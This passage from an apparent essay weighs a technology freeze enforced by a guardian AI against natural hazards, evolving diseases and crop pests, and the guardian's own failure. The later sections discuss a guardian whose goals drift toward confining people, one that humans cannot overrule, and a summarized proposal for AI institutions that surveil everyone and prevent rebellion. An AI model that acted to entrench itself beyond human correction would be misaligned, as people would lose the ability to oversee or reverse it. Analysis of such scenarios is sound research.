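Even the method that DART tested needs more work. In November 2026, the European spacecraft Hera sent back its first close pictures of Dimorphos. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater across the asteroid's whole width, while its other regions looked much as they had before the impact. Dimorphos was also tumbling, with hundreds of boulders in orbit nearby. According to The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*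 (2026), the mission's scientist, Michael Kueppers, told Reuters that engineers need to know what the impact did before they can use the method on another asteroid. A full freeze on new technology imposed the day after DART's success would have left engineers with little more than an impressive demonstration.

Searches for asteroids are further along. An undated NASA tally lists 874 known near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre wide, with about 50 still to find. It also lists 11,373 over 140 metres, large enough to devastate a region, with about 14,000 still to find, so about 45 percent of this group is known. NASA's planetary defence officer put that share at about 40 percent in February (The Washington Times, 2026). NASA hopes to find more with NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects the heat of dark asteroids and can look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. Universe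 Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives September 2027 as the planned launch date. The goal is to find at least two-thirds of the missing objects over 140 metres in five years, according to *NASA picks SpaceX rocket to launch asteroid threat hunter NEO Surveyor* (2025). Finding two-thirds would raise the known share to about 82 percent.

Searching for asteroids tells people whether they need to worry, though it cannot prevent an impact. EarthSky reports that none of the roughly 40,000 known near-Earth asteroids is a concern for the foreseeable future. For asteroids over 1 kilometre, if only the 50 or so still undiscovered could hit Earth soon, the risk is about 1 in 9 million per year, compared with a long-run average of 1 in 500,000. This is reassuring for a temporary freeze on technology but much less so for a permanent one, because the planets' gravity slowly changes asteroid orbits and makes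 them hard to predict far ahead. A civilization with frozen technology could keep searching with its old telescopes, but it would probably eventually find an asteroid it could not stop.

### Comets

Long-period comets come from the far edge of the solar system and may take thousands of years or more to return, so astronomers cannot catalogue them all in advance. They also usually move much faster than asteroids, so they hit harder. Comet Siding Spring shows how short the warning can be. An astronomer discovered it in January 2013, and in October 2014 it passed Mars at about a third of the distance between Earth and the Moon.

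If the comet had been heading for Earth, people would have had 21 months to design, build, launch and deliver a defence. Better telescopes could add some years of warning, but the defence would still need a spacecraft built in advance, probably carrying a nuclear explosive. That makes comets the hardest case for a guardian that permits protective technology only when a particular danger appears.

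### Eruptions

A supervolcanic eruption is harder to prevent than an asteroid impact, because nobody has tested a way to do it. Brian Wilcox and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed cooling the magma under Yellowstone by drilling in from the side and pumping water through the hot rock, then selling electricity generated from the steam. They estimated the cost at about $3.5 billion, but the cooling would advance only about a metre a year and take tens of thousands of years. *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions* (David Denkenberger and Robert Blair, 2018) lists 64 options, including venting the magma gradually and piling extra weight on the rock above it.

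Drilling into Yellowstone to prevent an eruption might instead set one off. A drilling crew in Iceland accidentally struck magma at Krafla in 2009 and no eruption followed, which is a little reassuring, but Krafla is far smaller than Yellowstone. A guardian following strong precaution could not allow the drilling, even though it could not call the volcano safe if left alone.

Humanity would probably survive a super-eruption. If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen, so each one cannot be very likely to cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues review the evidence on the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened about 74,000 years ago. People in South Africa thrived both before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time, although some researchers think the eruption nearly wiped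 humans out.

### Exploding stars and a brighter Sun

A supernova within a few tens of light years, or a gamma-ray burst pointed at Earth from much further away, could destroy much of the ozone layer. The extra ultraviolet light would harm crops and plankton even if people sheltered indoors. Astronomers know of no star that could pose this danger soon. A gamma-ray burst travels at the speed of light, so there would be no sign of it before it arrived. Present technology can stop neither event, and perhaps no technology could. Research could help people survive the aftermath, for example by finding ways to grow food without sunlight.

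The Sun's gradual brightening is the only one of these hazards that can be roughly dated. The Sun brightens by about 1 percent every 100 million years, and in about a billion years Earth will probably become too hot to keep its oceans, though some climate models give a later date. *Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) describes how people could move Earth outwards. About every 6,000 years, people would steer an object about 100 kilometres wide past Earth, and each pass would transfer a little of Jupiter's orbital energy to the planet. A single steering mistake could destroy nearly all life on the surface.

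Under a permanent full freeze, something else would almost certainly kill everyone before the Sun did. Five major mass extinctions have occurred in the past 541 million years. At that rate, about nine more will occur in the next billion years. If each of them killed everyone, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 10,000, even without counting smaller hazards.

### Extinction or the end of a civilization

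According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause human extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Far smaller events could end today's civilization because its eight billion people, unlike the hunter-gatherers who lived through a super-eruption, depend on yearly harvests and long supply lines.

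Events that might cause such a collapse are much more common than events that might cause extinction. If super-eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, the chance of one is about 1.2 percent during a 200-year freeze like Goertzel's and almost 6 percent over a thousand years. The older estimate of one every 1.1 million years lowers the 200-year chance to about 0.02 percent. Impacts by asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide add little to the 1.2 percent figure. A minor impact could also cause a disaster if a government mistook it for a nuclear attack and retaliated, although a guardian that had disarmed every state would remove that danger.

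Even under a full freeze on new technology, people could prepare for a volcanic winter by storing several years of food and building shelters with existing methods, and a guardian AI could make them do so. Research would make these defences cheaper and better, but storing the first few years of grain requires no invention. The objection from natural hazards is therefore weaker for a volcanic winter than for a large asteroid, which stored food cannot deflect.

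### The deflection dilemma

Some defences against natural hazards could also make people less safe. In 1994, Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. In *Pale Blue Dot*, published the same year, Sagan retold an old story about Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh that they blamed for a plague. The plague ended, but the marsh had also kept out their enemies, who later marched across the dry ground and destroyed the city.

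The danger could be large because far more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it. Suppose people can shift an asteroid's path by ten times Earth's radius. About a hundred times as many asteroids pass within that distance as hit the planet, so an attacker has about a hundred chances to cause an impact for every impact a defender has to prevent. Deflection makes people safer only if the chance that somebody diverts a given passing asteroid into Earth is below about 1 in 100.

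That may be an easy standard to meet. An attacker would need years, a large rocket programme and precise steering, and astronomers would have time to notice. A government that wanted to destroy an enemy already has nuclear missiles, which are faster and do not risk killing its own people. The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would accept dying too, but hardly any of them control a large rocket programme. If rockets became so cheap that small groups could move asteroids, Sagan and Ostro's worry would be much more serious.

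They preferred to search for asteroids first and to build the means of deflection only once somebody found one on a collision course. A guardian practising selective permission might do something similar, allowing telescopes but holding back deflection. This works for an asteroid that astronomers find 50 years before impact. For a comet like Siding Spring, the guardian would have to choose between keeping a dangerous machine ready and accepting the risk from the comet.

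### How long a freeze would have to last

Natural extinction risk is a weak objection to a technology freeze lasting a few centuries. Research could at most lower the natural hazard rate to zero, so if that rate is at most 1 in 870,000 per year, a ban would forgo no more than that much risk reduction each year, or about 1 in 4,000 over 200 years. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 implies a risk of more than 1 in 500 per year, over a thousand times as much, and nearly all of it is human-made. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that counting technology's power to reduce natural risks would only strengthen their case for faster growth. They are right about the direction of the effect, but it is very small over any period that governments plan for.

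Natural risk accumulates, so it would eventually outweigh the danger that a guardian's bans remove. At 1 in 870,000 per year, the risk of natural extinction would take about 159,000 years to reach the one in six that Ord describes. If the bans removed only a tenth of that danger, natural risk would cancel the gain after roughly 15,000 years. At the more pessimistic limit of 1 in 87,000, these times fall to about 16,000 and 1,500 years. If every super-eruption would end civilization, the risk of such a collapse would reach one in six in about 3,000 years.

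A temporary freeze on Goertzel's scale would therefore add almost no risk of extinction from natural hazards, but a permanent full freeze would eventually end in extinction. Even under a permanent freeze, natural hazards would be the main remaining danger only if the guardian's own fatal failures were rarer than 1 in 870,000 per year, and no machine has run long enough to demonstrate such reliability. Diseases are an exception, because crowded cities and air travel may have made them more dangerous than they were for most of the two million years on which these limits are based.

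The objection mostly doesn't apply if only the guardian may do research. The guardian could finish the asteroid surveys, keep a spacecraft ready for comets and spend 30,000 years cooling a volcano, which it would be better suited to do than any elected government. It could also keep deflection technology away from humans, but it would then be able to steer asteroids toward Earth itself, which would make a fault in the guardian more dangerous.

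People could at least check some of this work. A guardian could demonstrate its method on a harmless asteroid, as NASA did, and anyone with existing equipment could measure the result. NASA relied partly on volunteer astronomers around the world to detect the 0.15-second change in Didymos's orbit. The volunteers recorded 22 occasions when the asteroid passed in front of a star.

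## Evolving diseases and pests against fixed defences

Diseases and crop pests evolve, so a defence against them can stop working even if it is well maintained. An antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the others to multiply, so it gradually stops working as people use it. Asteroids don't adapt in this way, and a spacecraft that can deflect one today could still do so in a thousand years if somebody maintained it. But if a guardian AI kept medicine exactly as it is now, people would slowly become less safe.

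This steadily raises *d*, the chance that humanity's defences fail, in the formula for natural risk, *n* = *f* × *d*. Suppose the yearly chance of a fatal epidemic starts at one in a million. If it stays there, the total risk is 0.02 percent over 200 years and 0.1 percent over 1,000. If it doubles every century as defences wear out, the totals are 0.04 percent and about 14 percent. These rates are invented, but they show why worn-out defences could matter much more in a permanent freeze than in a temporary one.

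### The Red Queen

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen tried to explain why groups of related species in the fossil record seemed about equally likely to go extinct however long they had existed, even though older groups had had more time to adapt. He suggested that a species has to keep adapting just to survive, because its competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too. This is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

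The fossil pattern is weak evidence for this explanation, because asteroids and eruptions could also kill old and new groups alike. Some biologists think physical changes such as climate shifts drive evolution more than competition does. But the objection to a guardian depends only on the narrower claim that parasites adapt to their hosts' defences, which researchers can watch happen within days.

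Under a freeze on technology, people would still evolve, and each person's immune system would still learn to fight new infections. But a human generation takes about 25 years. In that time, the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes in a laboratory, could go through more than 650,000 generations.

### How bacteria become resistant

Resistance to an antibiotic usually develops through four processes:

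1. Mutation: bacteria make occasional errors when they copy their DNA, and a few of these errors happen to protect them, for example by altering the protein that the drug attacks.
2. Selection: the drug kills the vulnerable bacteria, and the resistant ones take over the food and space.
3. Spread: patients, travellers, animals and dirty water carry the resistant bacteria to new places.
4. Gene transfer: bacteria pass pieces of DNA to one another, sometimes across species, so a bacterium can acquire resistance to several drugs at once without any new mutation.

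If one cell division in a billion produces resistance to a drug, an infection of ten billion bacteria will probably include some resistant ones before the patient takes the first pill. If the doctor prescribes two drugs, and resistance to each requires a different, equally rare mutation, only about one cell in a billion billion will resist both, so the infection will almost certainly contain none. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. A full freeze would still allow this precaution, but gene transfer can defeat it if one piece of DNA carries resistance to both drugs.

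In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) filmed mutation and selection in *E. coli* on the MEGA-plate, a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. They filled it with bands of jelly that contained more antibiotic towards the middle, and added a softer layer on top in which the bacteria could swim. With the antibiotic trimethoprim, the first dose was 3 times the amount that normally stops the bacteria from growing, and each later dose was ten times the one before, up to 3,000 times the normal amount.

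The bacteria spread to the edge of the first dose and stopped until a mutant appeared that could grow there. Its descendants fanned out until they reached the next edge. The bacteria covered the highest dose in about 10 days. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, they took about 12 days to cover the highest dose, which was 20,000 times the normal amount. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later run with a third drug, in which *E. coli* reached the top dose within 9 days and became over 400 times more resistant than its ancestor.

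The bacteria needed the moderate doses to reach the highest one. When Baym and colleagues placed the highest dose directly beside a drug-free area, the bacteria could not cross into it. This suggests that weak doses, such as those left in a river or given by a doctor who prescribes too little, can help bacteria adapt to strong ones.

Baym and colleagues did not intend the dish to imitate a hospital. It had no immune system to kill the bacteria, and no patient could survive some of the doses. But the dish may also make resistance look harder to acquire than it is. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, which used a smaller version of the plate, points out that its experiments followed a single laboratory strain and left out gene transfer, a major cause of the spread of resistance in hospitals.

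### How many people resistance kills

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated deaths from resistant bacteria in 204 countries and territories, using 520 million records and statistical models to fill the gaps. They estimated that 1.14 million people who died in 2021 would have survived if their infections had responded to drugs. They forecast 1.91 million such deaths in 2050 and 39.1 million in total from 2025 to 2050.

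These totals are enormous, but they are not evidence that resistance is out of control. The death rate fell from 19.8 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 14.5 in 2021, and is forecast to reach 20.4 in 2050, roughly its 1990 level. Most of the forecast rise comes from an ageing population. After adjustment for age, the forecast rate falls slightly.

Bacteria did become harder to treat over this period. Naghavi and colleagues also counted everyone who died with a resistant infection, even those a working drug might not have saved. Between 1990 and 2019, growing resistance added about 675,000 deaths a year to this count, while better prevention and treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reduced it by about 3.1 million a year.

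Deaths caused by antibiotic resistance fell by more than half among children under five as many more families gained vaccines and clean water. A full freeze on new technology from 1990 would have blocked part of this improvement. People could still have laid water pipes, but the first vaccine that protected infants well against pneumococcus, the bacterium with the largest fall in these deaths, was not available until 2000.

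### What people could still update

How much a freeze weakens these defences depends on what it forbids. If a guardian forbade every change to a product, manufacturers would have to keep making the same flu vaccine while the virus changed, and the vaccine would soon protect hardly anyone. A technological freeze, as defined at the start, stops only *substantially* new technology. Manufacturers could still put new strains into the old vaccine, as they already do regularly. Most grow the virus in hens' eggs, a method from the 1940s. But the guardian would have to allow some laboratory work, because somebody has to collect viruses from patients and choose the strains.

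| Threat | Update with existing methods | Change that might count as new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | A new strain in the old vaccine | One vaccine against all strains |
| Resistant bacteria | A modified version of an old drug | A drug that attacks a new target |
| Wheat stem rust | Another known resistance gene, added by crossing plants | A resistance gene that does not exist in nature |

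Covid-19 gives some idea of how far updates can go. If a guardian had frozen technology at the end of 2019, people would have had no mRNA vaccines, because no regulator had approved one. But the Chinese company Sinovac made its vaccine by growing the virus and killing it, a method manufacturers had used with other viruses for decades. In a Brazilian trial, it prevented about half of symptomatic cases, while Pfizer's mRNA vaccine prevented about 95 percent in its main trial. The trials differed in other ways, but the old method was probably less effective, though still well worth having. For some diseases, even a weak vaccine may be out of reach. After more than forty years of research, nobody has an effective vaccine against HIV.

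The world already depends mostly on updated versions of existing antibiotics. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) counted 90 treatments in human trials or awaiting approval, down from 97 in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. To pass one of WHO's tests for innovation, a new drug must work against bacteria that resist existing drugs. Of 27 conventional antibiotics for priority infections other than tuberculosis, only five clearly passed, and ten more looked promising but lacked enough data.

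Regulators approved three conventional antibiotics between the end of 2023 and February 2025. WHO considered none of them innovative, but they are still useful. One combines an old antibiotic with an ingredient that blocks the enzymes bacteria use to destroy it, so it can treat some infections that had become resistant. A full freeze might allow such a combination as an update, though the guardian could call the added ingredient a new technology. But some bacteria may already have a defence against a close relative of an old drug. Naghavi and colleagues observe that resistance often appears before a new antibiotic goes on sale.

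### Wheat stem rust

Crop breeders have tried the same approach against stem rust, a fungus that can destroy 50 to 90 percent of a wheat harvest. *High-resolution mapping of SrTm4, a recessive resistance gene to wheat stem rust* describes how people controlled the fungus for decades by breeding resistant wheat and removing barberry bushes, its other host. From 1960, many breeders relied on *Sr31*, a resistance gene from rye.

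In 1998, scientists in Uganda found a new strain, Ug99, that could overcome *Sr31*, a defence that had lasted nearly forty years. Ug99 could infect roughly 90 percent of the world's wheat varieties, according to *Identification and characterization of wheat stem rust resistance gene Sr21*. *The broad use of the Pm8 resistance gene in wheat* traces the strain to a single event in which two fungi combined and exchanged nuclei.

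Breeders turned to other genes, and the fungus adapted again. *Mapping and Candidate Gene Analysis of an All-Stage Stem Rust Resistance Gene* lists three more genes that the fungus overcame and counts 15 variants of Ug99 in at least 13 countries. Egypt adopted two varieties that had resisted Ug99 in field tests, but *Physio-Biochemical, Anatomical, and Molecular Analysis of Resistant and Susceptible Wheat Cultivars* reports that both later became susceptible to stem rust. In Ethiopia, a different strain caused an epidemic in 2013 and 2014 in a variety that resisted Ug99.

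Under a full freeze, breeders could keep crossing known resistance genes into wheat until they ran out, but the supply may be small. *Identification of New Sources of Resistance to Wheat Stem Rust* reports that few genes in cultivated wheat work against the new strains of stem rust, which led to a search for more in wild relatives.

Breeders could make the supply of resistance genes last longer by combining them in the same plants. If ten useful genes remained, and the fungus had a 1 in 10 chance each year of overcoming any given one, breeders who used them one at a time would run out in about a century. Using them in five successive pairs would extend that to about five centuries, because the fungus would have only a 1 in 100 chance each year of overcoming both genes in a pair at once.

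The calculation assumes that no farmer anywhere plants one of the paired genes alone. If a farmer did, the fungus could adapt to the genes one at a time, just as Baym's bacteria crossed a weak dose before a strong one. A guardian could easily enforce a worldwide ban on planting the genes separately, which governments would find very hard to do. Even a guardian that did no research could therefore make existing defences last longer than people do now.

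### Antibiotics designed by AI

Research can add new antibiotics as well as conserve existing ones. *SyntheMol-RL* describes an AI system that searches 46 billion possible molecules for antibiotics that chemists can make. Researchers used it to look for a drug against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound and blood infections, and made 79 of the molecules. Thirteen strongly inhibited the bacterium in the laboratory, and seven of those were unlike known antibiotics. One of the 13, synthecin, worked in mice with wounds infected by MRSA, a strain that resists many standard drugs.

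A team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to design more than 36 million molecules. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* reports that the team tested 24 of them, and seven killed or inhibited the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes the team's two best candidates, one for gonorrhoea and one for MRSA, and reports success in mice.

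These results are early, and a drug that cures mice can still be useless or poisonous in people. Candidates often fail later too, and WHO's review found that developers had dropped ten from human trials in little more than a year. Freezing technology now would mean giving up a promising way to find antibiotics, but it is too soon to say how many medicines this method would have produced.

Under guardian-only research, the guardian could run these searches itself but would still need volunteers for the trials. Selective permission would probably also allow the research, because a new antibiotic is of little use to an attacker. However, detailed knowledge of how bacteria resist it might help somebody engineer a weapon.

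### Making old drugs last

A defender of a freeze can reply that people could do much more with the medicine they have. Every infection that clean water or a vaccine prevents needs no antibiotic. American deaths from infectious disease fell by more than half between 1900 and the late 1930s, before antibiotics were widely used. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care and wider access to existing antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths from 2025 to 2050, whereas a steady supply of new drugs against one large group of bacteria would prevent 11.1 million. The comparison overstates the advantage of better care, because the 92 million includes deaths from infections that are not resistant, but it is still a strong reason to think a frozen civilization could save many lives.

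People have not managed antibiotic resistance very well so far. Europe aimed to cut resistant infections with the hospital bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* by 5 percent, but AllAfrica's *Patients Running Out of Options As Antibiotics Stop Working Against Common Infections* (2026) reports that they rose by an estimated 72 percent between 2019 and 2025. Progress is possible, since bloodstream infections with another resistant bacterium, *Acinetobacter*, have almost halved since 2021. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) found that 173 countries have plans against resistance, but only 22 percent of countries say they have fully funded and carried them out. A guardian with power over hospitals and farms could carry out those plans.

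Many of the mutations that protect bacteria from a drug also slow their growth. If doctors stop using the drug, the vulnerable bacteria should gradually take over again. Suppose that resistant bacteria make up half the population and grow 1 percent more slowly per generation. At one generation a day, they would fall to one in a million in about four years. But Baym and colleagues saw slow-growing mutants acquire further mutations that restored their growth, more than 500 times in a single run with ciprofloxacin. If such mutations cut the disadvantage to 0.1 percent, the same fall would take about 38 years. The few resistant bacteria that remained would multiply again once doctors went back to the drug. People could therefore get more use out of old antibiotics by rotating them, but the drugs would probably never work as well as they did at first.

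### Extinction, collapse or a steady toll

Resistant bacteria will most likely cause a steady toll of deaths. If every antibiotic failed, surgery, childbirth and cancer treatment would become much more dangerous, but the human population was already growing before these drugs came into use in the 1930s.

Crop disease is more likely to cause a collapse, because so many people depend on a few plants. Wheat supplies roughly a fifth of the world's calories. If stem rust infected 90 percent of it and destroyed 50 to 90 percent of the infected crop, the world would lose about 9 to 16 percent of its calories. That could cause a terrible famine in countries that import wheat, but several staple crops would probably have to fail together for civilization to collapse worldwide. Stored food would give farmers time to plant something else.

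Extinction would almost certainly require a new pandemic, and even that would be unlikely to kill everyone. A disease spreads less easily as fewer people remain to infect. In the simple epidemic model used earlier, a virus that passes from each person to four others misses 2 percent of the population, or about 160 million people. If it passes to ten others, it misses about 360,000. The model also doesn't account for the isolation of people on remote islands. When Australians released the myxoma virus to control rabbits in 1950, it at first killed nearly all the rabbits it infected, but milder strains soon spread and the surviving rabbits became more resistant.

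However, a disease can wipe out one species if it persists in another. A fungus that infects many kinds of amphibians has probably destroyed dozens of species this way. A virus that lives in bats could likewise return to infect the human survivors of an earlier outbreak. Human extinction from a natural disease therefore seems very unlikely but not impossible, and an engineered virus might lack some of the limits on natural ones.

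Unlike asteroids, evolving diseases would make even a 200-year freeze deadly. New drugs might prevent 11.1 million deaths by 2050, or about 430,000 a year. If that rate held for 200 years, a full freeze would lead to about 85 million deaths, equal to roughly 1 percent of the number of people alive today. Someone who weighted every death equally and ignored the future generations lost to extinction would accept those deaths if the freeze cut the risk of extinction by a little more than one percentage point. A temporary freeze that let the guardian develop antibiotics could prevent many of them.

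## What a frozen civilization has left if its guardian fails

A guardian AI can keep supplying new antibiotics only while it works. The risk that it causes a catastrophe itself, *g* in the formula for total risk, is a state risk with two parts:

*g* = *w* × *u*

Here *w* is the yearly chance that the guardian goes wrong, and *u* is the chance that people cannot recover when it does.

Suppose a guardian fails once in 10,000 years on average, and people repair it after every failure they survive. If they recover from 99 failures in 100, the risk of a permanent catastrophe over 1,000 years is about 0.1 percent. If they recover from only half, the risk is about 5 percent over 1,000 years and 39 percent over 10,000. The break-even times for a freeze therefore depend as much on what people can do without the guardian as on how well its makers built it.

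A freeze tends to raise *u*. People who rely on the guardian's defences have little reason to keep their own, and they lose skills they no longer use. If nobody outside the guardian does science, nobody can catch its mistakes.

### Four ways for a guardian to fail

| Failure | Example | What a developing society could do | What a society under a full freeze could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | A fault stops the guardian everywhere at once | Use its own police and laboratories, and build a replacement | Run old equipment from old manuals |
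| Slow drift of goals | "Protecting people" gradually comes to mean confining them | Compare its conduct with its original goals, and design a way to correct it | Notice the change, but invent nothing to stop it |
| Wrong model of the world | The guardian believes that a dangerous bat virus cannot infect humans | Test the belief in an independent laboratory | Find out when people fall ill |
| Threat outside its mandate | The makers told it only to prevent war, and a comet approaches | Design a defence | Ask the guardian to lift the ban |

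Of the ways the guardian can fail, only a breakdown removes it. In the other cases it still has its robots and surveillance, so even a society that was still developing new technology might be unable to overrule it. But a breakdown is also dangerous, because it suddenly frees the people the guardian had been restraining. If the guardian had policed the world for three centuries, no human police force would have any experience of stopping them.

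*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how long a collapse of civilization lasts from whether people can recover from it. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. The paper adds that people might recover from a collapse and still be permanently disempowered. If the guardian's goals have drifted, there is a real possibility that people would rebuild their cities but never regain control of their future.

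### The case that a guardian could last for millions of years

The best case that *w* could be tiny is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build an institution that would competently pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. One of their examples, an institution that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction, is close to a guardian AI. They claim only that such long-lasting institutions are feasible, and they warn that one with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk.

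They first argue that an AGI-based institution could preserve its goals better than written laws and scriptures can. Those texts record only a little of what their writers thought, so later readers have to guess how to apply them. The institution could store whole minds that understood its goals in detail, and start up a fresh copy of one whenever a hard case arose.

Computers can also protect stored information from decay by keeping several copies and taking the majority value. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the chance that most of them flip is about 1 in 3,400, and with nine it is about 1 in 82 million. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps would then take a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even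 for a very long calculation.

This arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. If a design flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting all nine copies at once, adding more copies cannot bring the chance of failure below 1 in 10,000. Finnveden and colleagues accept this limit and give the example of a meteor that hits a computer and damages everything in it. They propose spreading copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

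Perfect storage does not guarantee that the guardian's goals stay the same, because a guardian has to learn about the world and learning might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues propose several checks:

- The institution could often reset its AI systems to a version it had already tested.
- It could give many copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they reached the same decision.
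- Supervisors that had not seen the troubling information could review the decisions of systems that had.
- Testers could put copies through simulated emergencies and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.
- If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could avoid that argument, or halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

They worry less about natural disasters. They cite an estimate that natural existential risk is about 1 in 10,000 this century, and note that the main global threat from large asteroids and eruptions is dust that blocks sunlight. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the sky cleared.

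The last step is to stop anyone from overthrowing the institution. They think it could do this indefinitely, except perhaps against alien civilizations. It could assign one AI to watch each person. When they wrote, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year per person. That is far more than Bostrom's $140 for a freedom tag, but they expect computing to become much cheaper and doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary.

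| Step | Engineering claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving goals | Copies and votes make storage errors extremely rare | Errors strike the copies independently |
| Surviving local disasters | Distant copies can replace any that a disaster destroys | Nothing reaches all the copies at once |
| Giving an AI the right goals | Makers can test and inspect it at length | They solve this problem before they hand over power |
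| Preventing drift | Resets and votes remove random changes | Learning does not push every copy the same way, or the checks notice when it does |
| Surviving natural disasters | Machines can run without sunlight | The machines' survival is what matters |
| Preventing rebellion | AI labour makes surveillance affordable | The institution already dominates the world, and nobody finds a way to hack it everywhere |

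Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid. They are less sure about giving an AI the right goals and preventing drift, and they cannot rule out every source of drift. Their main uncertainty about keeping control is cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralized world but could not in a divided one.

The engineering claims are strong and give good reason to doubt that a machine must wear out within a few centuries. They are much less reassuring if the guardian was wrong from the start. Error correction preserves a mistaken belief about bat viruses as faithfully as a true one, and resetting a copy to its original state also restores its original blind spot.

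The argument about natural disasters also concerns the institution's survival, not humanity's. Finnveden and colleagues say that pandemics are no threat to an AI civilization, since it does not run on biological hardware and need not rely on humans. A guardian could therefore count as fully stable even if everyone it was supposed to protect had died.

A freeze does help with stability. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted complete stagnation, because its AI systems would meet few new situations. So a full freeze can lower *w* while raising *u*. If the freeze raises the chance that people cannot recover from 1 percent to 50 percent, the guardian has to go wrong one-fiftieth as often to keep *g* the same.

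### What people forget when a machine does the work

There is some evidence on how quickly people lose skills to a machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). The doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

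The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3 percent, which was still lower than before AI was introduced, though chance could explain that difference.

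According to Fortune (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI. But the clinics were also busier in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed 1,382 examinations, up from 795. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the patients may have differed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which could greatly affect what they found.

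A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients at the start and 27.2 percent at the end, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI and showed no significant change afterwards, but some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

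Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. When the study measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI performed better later.

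This is weak evidence about a guardian in either direction. The experienced doctors had all learned to work without AI, and they had colleagues who could do so too. After a guardian had provided medical care for three centuries, there might be nobody left who had ever learned to practice medicine without it.

Even a wealthy government can lose a skill that its workers stop using. An American factory made a material code-named Fogbank for nuclear warheads until 1989. When the government wanted more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Engineers needed years to make it again, partly because the original process had depended on an impurity that modern methods removed. They succeeded, but they had working scientists to help them find out what had gone wrong.

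### Rebuilding after a collapse

If a guardian's failure brought down civilization, people might still rebuild it. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that very few people have studied this question seriously. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considers a collapse so severe that the survivors return to hunting and gathering. She thinks they would probably take up farming again if the climate allowed it, since people invented farming independently in several places. Industry is harder to predict because the Industrial Revolution happened only once, although some historians believe that ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing.

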